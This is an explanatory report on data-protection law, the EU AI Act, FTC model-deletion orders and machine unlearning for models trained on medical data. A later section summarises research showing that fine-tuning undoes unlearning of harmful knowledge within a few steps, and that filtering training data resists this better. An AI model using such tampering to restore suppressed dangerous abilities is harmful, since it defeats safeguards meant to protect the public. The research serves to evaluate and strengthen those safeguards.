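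A more recent health model covers more conditions. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings of the brain, heart, muscles and breathing of about 65,000 people. They froze its weights and trained a small added network on its features and on patients' later diagnoses. From one night's sleep, the system predicted 130 conditions with a concordance index, the proportion of pairs of people ranked in the right order of risk, of at least 0.75. The index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death and 0.81 for heart attacks. The added network also received each person's age and sex, which alone would predict a good deal about dementia and death. Even so, a person who visits a clinic about poor sleep has little reason to think that the recording could help to build a test for dementia.

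### Who answers for what along the chain

Suppose an eye hospital in the EU photographs people with diabetes to check for retinal damage. A university uses the photographs to train a general model like RETFound and publishes the weights. A software company adapts the model to predict heart attacks, using 1,000 labelled photographs from another clinic. A life insurer buys the adapted model and runs it on photographs that applicants supply. The table assumes that both sets of weights are anonymous.

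| Link | Personal data it controls | Purpose that binds it | Where that purpose lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye hospital | Its patients' photographs | Diagnosis and treatment, plus compatible uses such as research with safeguards | It does not lapse while the photographs are identifiable |
| University | Its copy of those photographs | The research for which it received them | In the published weights |
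| Software company | The clinic's 1,000 labelled photographs | The purpose for which the clinic supplied them | In the adapted weights |
| Insurer | Applicants' photographs and risk scores | The purpose it has stated to applicants | It does not lapse while the data is identifiable |

Each organisation is a controller of some personal data. If the hospital and the university decide together why and how to use the photographs, Article 26 of the GDPR makes them joint controllers, and they must agree who carries out which duties. If the insurer commissions the adaptation and sets its aims and methods, the software company may be only a processor for the clinic's photographs.

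The original purpose stops applying at the second link, when the university publishes the weights. RETFound shows how abruptly this can happen. A research ethics committee approved the use of the patients' data, and the developers had support under section 251, the English rule that lets researchers use confidential patient information without consent. Zhou and colleagues explain that anyone who wants the Moorfields photographs must go through a structured application because of the risk that someone could identify the patients. To download the weights, a person has to share contact details and accept the conditions on Zhou's *Model Card for RETFound_MAE_MEH*, which include a licence that forbids commercial use.

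The licence, which relies on copyright and contract, would stop the software company from selling its heart model without permission. It restricts commercial use but does not limit the model to medicine. A public employer that screened its staff with an adapted version could argue that its use was not commercial.

Under data protection law, the software company must justify its use of the clinic's 1,000 photographs, and an inspector can check whether heart research is compatible with the reason the clinic took them. The company never holds the 1.6 million images used to train the general model, so it does not have to justify their use, even though 1,000 photographs would not have been enough without them.

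The adapted weights are also less certain to be anonymous than the general ones. Fine-tuning passes over a small dataset many times, 50 in RETFound's case, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. This matters for projects that share weights between institutions instead of data, such as Global RETFound, which the Chinese University of Hong Kong leads. It has more than 100 study groups in over 65 countries, and some of them fine-tune models locally and share only the weights. The university says this ensures no leakage of patient data, but that is true only if nobody can recover data from the weights, which the partners would have to test.

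### The AI Act's idea of purpose

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates products. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include certain safety-related products, such as many medical devices, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and pricing life and health insurance.

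Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Like the purpose in data protection law, it must be stated in advance, but it applies to the finished system and not to the training data. The provider may choose any lawful purpose. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider why personal data was originally collected when they manage their training data, but the Act has no test of whether the system's purpose is compatible with that original purpose.

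A provider can widen a system's intended purpose by failing to exclude uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements show the system ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, but under them a provider is responsible for foreseeable capabilities it has not ruled out, whereas under the CNIL's approach a developer can widen its own purpose by listing more foreseeable capabilities.

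Article 25 deals with people who change a system that is already on the market. They become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if they

- put their own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the software company sells its heart model to doctors as a high-risk medical device and the insurer uses it to set premiums, the insurer has changed its intended purpose and becomes the provider. If the insurer builds its own pricing system from the university's weights, it is the provider anyway. If the software company itself markets the tool to insurers, the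 company is the provider and the insurer is a deployer.

These rules do not depend on fine-tuning. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European policy think tank that had input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a firm that connects a general chat system to a template for ranking job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any weights. But a company that retrains its recruitment software every year on new applications, without changing its purpose, may have no new duties.

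CERRE also describes cases where the boundary is unclear. For example, a firm might give all its employees a general assistant, which personnel staff then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates while still ranking them by hand. It is uncertain whether this changes the assistant's intended purpose. If it does, a very large number of ordinary users could become providers. A system that plans and acts by itself raises a harder problem, because it might enter a high-risk field while pursuing a broader goal, even though nobody decided to use it there.

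A provider can prepare for later changes by making its original assessment broad, since changes it has foreseen are not substantial modifications. Vague purposes give controllers similar flexibility under the GDPR, but a high-risk provider has to assess the risks of whatever it includes, so a broader assessment takes more work.

### One third of the original computation

Article 25 of the AI Act covers systems, meaning products that people can use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whose providers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Act does not specify who is responsible after someone other than the provider fine-tunes a model.

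The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. For many language models, one can estimate the total as

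C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data, counting a token again each time training repeats it.

Training a language model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose. A third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

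An insurer now fine-tunes this model to estimate from a telephone call whether the caller is depressed. It trains on 50,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, labelled with the customers' later claims, and goes over them three times. Training on these 300 million tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.002% of the computation used to train the original model. The insurer would need more than 800 million such transcripts to reach a third of that computation. If the insurer did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the Commission would substitute a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model of this kind. The insurer would still be more than 2,000 times below it.

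The insurer has turned a general assistant into a tool for judging people's mental health, but the rule does not take this change of purpose into account. The rule is meant to be narrow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. The Commission chose computation as the measure because developers can estimate it easily, though it concedes that computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

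RETFound falls outside these rules altogether. It was trained on eight processors for two weeks. Assuming they ran at half their peak speed of about 300 trillion operations a second, the Commission's method for estimating computation from hardware gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the general-purpose threshold. The model also does not produce language or make pictures from text. At the same assumed speed, adapting it with 1,000 images takes about 0.01% of the original computation.

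Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025) give another reason to doubt that computation tracks ability in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model*. They trained a smaller model, RETFound-Green, on 75,000 public images with 400 times less computation than the original RETFound, at an estimated cost of under $100 compared with more than $10,000. Across disease-detection tasks on six datasets, RETFound-Green significantly outperformed the other models in 36 comparisons, while the original did so in 7. A better training method made up for the difference in computation, and the one-third criterion cannot detect that kind of improvement.

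Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem of purpose either, because none of the duties it triggers requires the new use to be related to the purpose for which the original data was collected. A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification and account for copyright in the additional data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk. The insurer's pricing tool is subject to the rules on high-risk systems even if the insurer uses too little computation to cross the threshold.

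### The amendments of July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review. Changes to the GDPR are still being negotiated separately. For fine-tuned models, the main effect of the Omnibus is to delay the duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and insurance, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk products such as medical devices move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. An insurer that starts using a depression model in December 2026 therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet, and may not have to in December 2027 either. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, Article 111(2) applies the Act to systems already in use before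 a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The GDPR applies to the insurer throughout.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their separate timetable. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

Article 25 already required the first provider to cooperate with the person who takes over and supply the necessary information. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, specifies that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It also expressly lists suppliers of AI models among those who must make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses their product. If the software company built its heart model on a general model, it would have to agree with the supplier what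 information and help it needs. The Act exempts some suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

These changes help the new provider make a safer system, but they do not require the first provider to pass on the purpose of its training data or to approve the new use. Under Article 25, a first provider can even avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Anyone who ignores this apparent limit on purpose becomes the new provider in the usual way. Whether they also breach a contract depends on their agreement with the first provider.

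### Whether rules at the point of use are enough

There is a good case for placing the duties on whoever uses the adapted model. That organisation chooses the purpose, knows the setting and can change its decision. A university that trains a retinal model cannot foresee every use, and may have published the model solely for research, which the AI Act largely exempts. Callers and applicants suffer the harm, and the rules on high-risk systems and on personal data both apply when an insurer assesses them. These rules apply whatever the model's origin, even if it was trained on data that was never personal. Restricting the general model could do more harm than good, because a hospital fine-tuning it on a few hundred images to detect a rare eye disease needs the same weights as the insurer.

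This argument is strong for the callers, but even there it has gaps. Annex III covers life and health insurance, so a car insurer that raised premiums for people it judged to be depressed would fall outside that entry, though the GDPR would still require the insurer to justify using health data. CERRE also notes that the AI Act does not appear to oblige a modifier to tell the original provider about its changes, and that a company with many customers may be unable to monitor what they build. Providers must normally register high-risk systems in an EU database, but this depends on the provider recognising that its system is high-risk.

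The rules that apply when a model is used do little to protect the patients. Even if the life insurer complies fully with the AI Act by managing risks, testing for bias, keeping records, having staff oversee the results and obtaining applicants' explicit consent, it may still price policies with a model that gained most of its ability from photographs of patients' eyes taken for diabetes care. After the university published the weights, nobody along the chain had to check whether this use was compatible with that care. A compatibility test at publication would come too early to identify the insurer, and a test at use would apply to a company that holds none of the patients' data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a purpose limitation for models to close this gap.

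Until then, a developer who wants later users to keep to a model's original purpose has to write that purpose into the licence, and the AI Act gives it a small reason not to. Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. The European Commission interprets this exemption as excluding licences that allow only non-commercial or research use, because the licence must generally permit use for any purpose. The licence may contain proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore probably forbid insurers to score people's mental health and keep the exemption, but would probably lose it by releasing the same model for healthcare only.

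## Deleting a model, a person's data or a capability

A licence does not help when a developer should never have trained a model, when a patient changes her mind about the use of her data after training, or when a model has abilities its developer never wanted. Lawyers and engineers discuss all these cases as "removal", but the word covers different things. An authority can order a company to delete a whole model. A developer can remove the influence of one person's data and keep the rest, or try to remove a capability so that the model can no longer do something it learned.

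Deleting the model is the most direct answer to a breach of purpose limitation. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' recordings for an incompatible purpose, the model is a product of the breach. Removing one person's data respects that person's withdrawal but does not limit what the model can be used for. To hold a model to its original purpose after the data is gone, a developer would have to remove the abilities that other purposes rely on, which is the hardest kind of removal. Even that would not prevent the reuse in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, because the insurer wants the same ability the hospital built the model to have.

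### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. The company was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski lists six more such orders between 2021 and 2024, including these three.

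| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they had closed their accounts | Photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, face data made without consent, and all models developed with users' biometric information |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without parental permission | The children's data and all models developed with it |
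| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Images collected for the system, and algorithms and other products developed from them |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, so one user's photograph was enough to require a model's deletion. The definition also covers models whose weights reveal nothing about anyone, so anonymity would not exempt the hospital's depression model from an order in these terms. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models. Before it trained a new face recognition model on users' pictures, it also had to tell them every intended purpose, separately from its privacy policy, and obtain their express consent. This requirement is close to the European duty to specify a purpose, but it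 binds only one company and exempts products offered only outside the United States.

WW and Kurbo also paid a $1.5 million penalty, and the FTC let them keep a child's data if they had since obtained a parent's consent. The FTC went further with Rite Aid, requiring it to instruct third parties to delete the images and anything developed from them. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own images and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties.

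Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that these orders combine two distinct remedies. Everalbum and WW had to delete models because they had wrongly obtained or used the data behind them. Rite Aid had to delete models because its system harmed the people it was used on, and Lee compares that remedy to recalling a dangerous product. Only the remedy for misused data resembles purpose limitation. An order like Rite Aid's would do more for the insurer's callers, because it does not depend on how anyone obtained the patients' recordings.

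Daniel Wilf-Townsend, another legal scholar whose work Kaminski reviews, objects that the FTC has in effect adopted a rule of "no bad bytes", under which one unlawful item in the training data requires deletion of the model, even if the item contributed almost nothing to it. He wants authorities to consider how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the company is, what hardship deletion would cause and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Kaminski replies that this value could be so hard to estimate that deletion would lose one of its main advantages, that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation.

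Wilf-Townsend's criterion would support deleting the hospital's depression model if the hospital had misused the recordings, because the model depends entirely on them. It would usually not support deleting a general language model that had learned from a few thousand doctors' letters among trillions of words. That seems right as a judgement about profit but less so as one about purpose, because a patient whose letter helped to train an office assistant has suffered the same breach whether or not the letter made the assistant better. The stronger reason to keep the language model is that deleting it would also hurt everyone who relies on it. Lee makes a similar point about chains of developers, where a deletion order may harm others and leave the wrongdoer unaffected. If a university had to delete a general retinal model, a hospital that had adapted it to a rare eye disease could suffer for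 a mistake it had no part in.

The most recent American case involves a change of purpose. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photographs to Clarifai, an AI company that wanted them for training face recognition models. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which OkCupid and its owner accepted in March, forbids both companies from misrepresenting their purposes for collecting and sharing information. It does not require anyone to delete photographs or models.

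Clarifai deleted both the data and the models anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the data, and told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted the models. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC may not issue another order like Everalbum's for some time. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

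European authorities have a wider choice of measures. Fox Rothschild (2024), a law firm summarising the EDPB's opinion on AI models, lists a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of some or all of the training data or of the model itself. Before ordering erasure of the model, an authority must consider whether this is proportionate and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. If the hospital had used all its recordings for an incompatible purpose, it would have nothing lawful left to retrain on, which would make deletion easier to justify. The developer of the language model could retrain it without the doctors' letters, but at great expense, so a regulator might reasonably settle for a fine and an order to leave the letters out of the next version.

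None of these orders can recall a model that the public has already downloaded. Even Rite Aid only had to tell others to delete their copies.

### One patient in 10,000 withdraws

Suppose the hospital lawfully trained its depression model on recordings of 10,000 patients, relying on their consent, and one of them now withdraws. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, she can have her data erased if the hospital has no other legal basis for keeping it. There is an exception where erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it, and the EDPB confirmed, when presenting its draft guidelines on research, that limits may apply to the right of erasure. Losing one recording in 10,000 would hardly impair a study, so the hospital would probably have to delete hers.

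It is less clear whether the hospital must also change the model. The right to erasure can extend to the weights only if they contain her data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that computer scientists often read Article 17 as applying to trained models, although the question is still open. The paper considers it extreme to read the article as forcing a company to delete a model trained on thousands of other people's data because one person asks. Machine unlearning began as an attempt to remove only that person's influence without deleting the whole model.

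Unlearning methods are judged against a model retrained from scratch without the data. A method achieves exact unlearning if its result matches that model. But training involves chance, for example in the order of the recordings, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. "Matching" therefore means that the method produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

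Exact unlearning is easy when a model depends on the data only through a few sums. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits the idea of machine unlearning to Cao and Yang, whose method updates such sums instead of retraining the model. A crude version of the depression model, for example, might use only the length of a speaker's pauses. If the 5,000 patients with depression paused for 0.80 seconds on average, a total of 4,000 seconds, and the 5,000 without it paused for 0.60 seconds, the model would classify anyone above the midpoint, 0.70 seconds, as depressed.

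The patient who withdraws had depression, and her pauses averaged 2.0 seconds. The hospital subtracts her from the total and the count, so the average for patients with depression becomes 3,998 ÷ 4,999 = 0.79976 seconds, and the midpoint falls to 0.69988 seconds. This is the model the hospital would have built if she had never taken part, and its answers differ from the original's only for speakers whose pauses lie between 0.69988 and 0.70 seconds. The model can still diagnose depression because it was built from the other 9,999 patients' data, and it will still classify the woman as depressed if she later telephones the insurer.

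Whether this is enough depends on why she withdrew. Bogen and colleagues argue that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still draw conclusions about that person from what it learned from others. That would satisfy a patient who no longer wanted the hospital to hold a recording of her voice, but not one who withdrew because the hospital planned to sell the model to insurers. An insurer could still use the model in the same way, even if 100 other patients also withdrew.

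### How SISA limits retraining

A neural network has no sums that the hospital could simply correct, because each adjustment in training depends on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, dealt with this by limiting how far one person's data can spread. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With its 10,000 patients, the hospital could use it like this:

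1. It divides the patients at random into 20 groups, called shards, of 500 each.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into ten slices of 50 patients. Each model trains on one slice, then on two, and so on up to ten, and the hospital saves the weights before adding another slice.
4. To assess a new recording, it runs all 20 models and takes the majority's answer.

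Suppose the recording of the patient who withdraws is in the eighth slice of its shard. The hospital deletes the recording and every saved version of the model that had learned from it. It goes back to the weights it saved after the seventh slice and repeats the rest of the training without her recording. The other 19 models never learned from it, so they need no change. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) classes SISA as exact for this reason.

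Bourtoule and colleagues assume that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. On that assumption, training one of the 20 models takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work, and repeating the last three steps takes 8 + 9 + 10 = 27. That is about half the work for one model and 2.5% of the work for all 20. If the patient had been in the first slice, the hospital would have had to retrain her model completely. For a shard with R slices, the average share of the work that it has to repeat is

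(2R + 1) ÷ 3R

which is 70% for ten slices and never falls below two thirds. Most of the saving therefore comes from the shards.

The saving also shrinks as more people withdraw. If 100 patients (1% of the collection) withdraw at about the same time, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the hospital would have to retrain nearly all its models. It could handle many withdrawals together, as Bogen and colleagues suggest for ordinary retraining, but people would then wait longer for their data's influence to disappear.

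The method also requires the hospital to store 200 saved versions of the weights and, for retraining, to keep the recordings of everyone who has not withdrawn. Each model learns from only 500 patients, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the combination as an "ensemble of weak learners". According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning*, SISA does not reduce accuracy on simple tasks but needs techniques such as transfer learning on complex ones. Transfer learning means starting from an already trained model, as in fine-tuning.

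This remedy weakens the guarantee. If all 20 models start from the same general model, the data that trained it has influenced every one of them. The hospital can then honour its own patients' withdrawals exactly, but it cannot honour a withdrawal by someone whose data trained the general model. Only the general model's developer could do that, and the hospital would have to start again from the corrected version.

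Majority voting suits a model that chooses between a few answers. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* tested SISA on models that estimate totals or generate artificial records, which required designing other ways to combine the results. Bogen and colleagues add that methods of this kind are very expensive for generative models, and that nobody can apply them afterwards to a model whose developer did not plan for them, such as Meta's Llama 3.

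### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining by adjusting the existing weights. It aims for a model that is statistically close to a retrained one, and researchers usually express how close with two numbers, ε and δ. Let A be the training method, D the training data, z the record to be removed and U the unlearning method. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

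Pr[U(A(D), D, z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without z) ∈ S] + δ

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose that 20% of the models retrained without the patient's recording would be unusually confident about her voice by chance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, at most 22.1% of the adjusted models can be this confident, because the share can grow by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An insurer who noticed this confidence would learn almost nothing about whether her recording had been in the training data. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148, and the guarantee no longer excludes anything of interest. A developer's claim that a method is "(ε, δ)-certified" therefore means little without the values of ε and δ.

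The definition closely resembles that of differential privacy. Some researchers argue that a model trained with strong differential privacy does not need unlearning, because no single person's record has much influence on it.

Bogen and colleagues point out that the guarantees of approximate methods rest on theoretical assumptions and can fail when a real system does not meet them. Nearly all these methods come from work on models that sort inputs into categories, and they do not carry over easily to generative models.

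### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which excludes the influence of chosen training data, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. They argue that neither can substitute for the other. The techniques that developers call unlearning in language models usually suppress outputs. A developer can do this by training the model further to avoid them or by placing a filter between the model and its users, but the original data may still have shaped the weights.

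Suppression can satisfy some rules, but not one that requires a company to remove the data. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Google had to hide certain search results about a person in the EU versions of its search engine, but it did not require Google to delete the underlying information.

Removing data does not guarantee that an output will disappear, because models generalise. A model that has never seen a particular telephone number may still produce it because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse, yet the generator can draw a recognisable Mickey, apparently because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

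A user can also supply information that the developer removed. If a question includes a chemical fact deleted from the model, the model may reason with it as if it had never been removed. A model can also infer deleted health information. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person whose records a developer has removed completely. A user gives the model that person's age and address, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people.

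These arguments are weaker for a model with a fixed list of answers. A developer can remove a diagnosis from the hospital's model by deleting all the examples of it and retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports that removing a whole category from an ordinary network meant retraining all of it, and uses SISA to reduce the work. SISA can save little if every shard contains examples of the category, so a developer would have to plan in advance which categories it might want to remove.

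To delete a capability from a general-purpose model, a developer first has to decide what the capability includes. Deleting texts that describe dangerous molecules leaves the ordinary chemistry from which a capable model could work them out, and deleting all chemistry would ruin the model for students. Bogen and colleagues trace the hope of a model that can do "everything but X" to the older idea of a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. Nobody has built such a computer, and the computer scientist Ed Felten called the idea the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer.

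They also point out that a harmless output can serve a harmful use, which is the objection that matters most for purpose limitation. Removing the model's ability to estimate depression would stop the insurer, but it would also deprive doctors of the tool. Removal can help only where the unwanted use needs an ability that the wanted use does not. For example, the hospital could try to remove its model's ability to recognise individual speakers, which the diagnosis does not require.

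Bogen and colleagues arguably set the bar too high, since few laws demand perfection. They partly agree, and advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each field. In their view, a company that removed the data it could identify and suppressed related outputs should not face enormous fines because the model's outputs still come close to the information. But this advice depends on suppression being hard to undo, and recent experiments suggest that it isn't in models with published weights.

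### How long suppression lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which can restore an ability its developer had suppressed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether suppressed facts are really gone. They took models in which other researchers' unlearning methods had suppressed certain facts, and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which nobody could guess from the ones used in retraining. Since the retraining had not supplied these answers, the models must have kept them.

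In 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested leading techniques for removing harmful abilities against five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model's internal workings. Fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. By comparison, training a language model from scratch takes many thousands of steps.

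Both studies involved deliberate attempts to restore an ability, but an ability can also return unintentionally. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model regained dangerous biological knowledge after further training on unrelated, harmless material. A company that adapts a published model to answer customers' letters might therefore unknowingly restore an ability that the model's developer had suppressed.

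These results matter less for hosted access, because customers cannot alter the weights. When the weights are published, a suppressed ability is better understood as switched off than as removed. An authority that allowed a model's release because the developer had suppressed its ability to identify patients would be relying on every later user not to restore that ability.

### Filtering the data before training

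A developer can also leave the relevant material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They built a multi-stage filter to exclude texts about biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

The filtered models performed much worse on the excluded subject and as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. In earlier work, those safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

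This is the best evidence so far that a developer can limit what a published model can do. The amount of further training was also realistic, since fine-tuning a model of similar size on the insurer's 50,000 call transcripts would take about as many tokens. But the experiment does not show what would happen with much more training, which a company or government with enough money could do.

O'Brien and colleagues report another limit: the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user put it into the prompt or a search tool supplied it, because filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to read and reason. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences. Filtering also cannot be applied to existing models, because it requires training a new one.

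Filtering training data will not work equally well for every capability. Knowledge of biological threats is a body of facts, and a model that was not trained on them needs another source. Estimating depression from a voice is a skill that depends mostly on general features of speech, such as pitch and pauses, and a company can teach a model the rest with a modest number of labelled calls. RETFound's developers first trained it on retinal images without diagnoses, and others can still adapt it to predict heart attacks. Removing all mention of psychiatry from a general speech model's training data would make the model worse for doctors and might only slightly delay an insurer with its own labelled recordings.

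Filtering by subject is also hard to do accurately. A doctor's letter may mention an illness in only a word or two, and a filter strict enough to catch every such letter would discard a great deal of harmless text. For purpose limitation, filtering by source works better. A developer can exclude everything from a particular hospital or dating site and keep a record of that decision. This keeps people's data out of a model trained for a purpose they did not agree to, even if the model learns the same skill from other people's data.

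### What an authority could check

Enforcing an order to delete a model depends heavily on the company's word. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. For 20 years, the order also lets the FTC demand records with ten days' notice, interview staff who agree to it, and pose as a customer. An inspector can establish that a file is gone from a particular server, but none of these checks can prove that nobody kept a copy. The evidence can be thin. Reuters reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photographs, but only assured a politician's office that it had deleted the models. Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

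An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether a developer has removed one patient's data. Training involves chance, and the same weights could in principle result from training with or without her recording. The inspector has to examine the procedure instead. SISA makes this easier because the hospital can show which shard held her recording and which saved version it went back to. With the remaining recordings and a log of the random choices, the inspector could repeat the retraining of that one model and compare the results. Approximate unlearning does not allow this check. It offers only a proof, and an expert would have to compare the proof's assumptions with what the hospital did.

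Membership inference can add some evidence about whether the hospital has removed the patient's data from the model. If the model is still unusually confident about her voice, the hospital probably has not. Ordinary confidence proves less, because a better attack might still detect her data. The test also requires the recording that the hospital has deleted, so the patient would have to supply a copy.

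Tests of a capability are lopsided in the same way. An authority can prove that a model can identify a speaker by getting it to do so, but failure shows only that the authority's own attempts did not work. Che and Casper's results suggest that prompting alone reveals little about a model whose weights are public. A serious test would have to include further training, in proportion to what a later user could afford.

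Training data is easier to inspect than a model because, as Bogen and colleagues observe, a developer can search a dataset like a database but can't search a model that way. If a company says that it left out OkCupid's photographs or a hospital's letters, an inspector can look for them, provided the company kept the dataset and a record of its sources. The search may miss copies that reached the dataset by another route. It also doesn't show which abilities the model gained from the data. Even if an inspector confirmed that a speech model had never been trained on data from psychiatric patients, an insurer could still adapt that model to estimate depression.

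## Proposals to bind the model itself to a purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would restrict what people may do with a model, rather than destroy its weights through deletion or change them through unlearning. An insurer that obtained the hospital's depression model could use it only for the purpose for which patients gave their recordings, even if the weights contained no personal data. No EU law yet contains such a rule.

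### A rule for models and a rule for datasets

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call their proposal purpose limitation for models. Its main rule is that people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Because the insurer could also train its own model on the hospital's anonymised recordings, a separate rule for datasets requires anyone who trains a model to prove the purposes for which the data was originally collected, and to keep the model's training and use within them.

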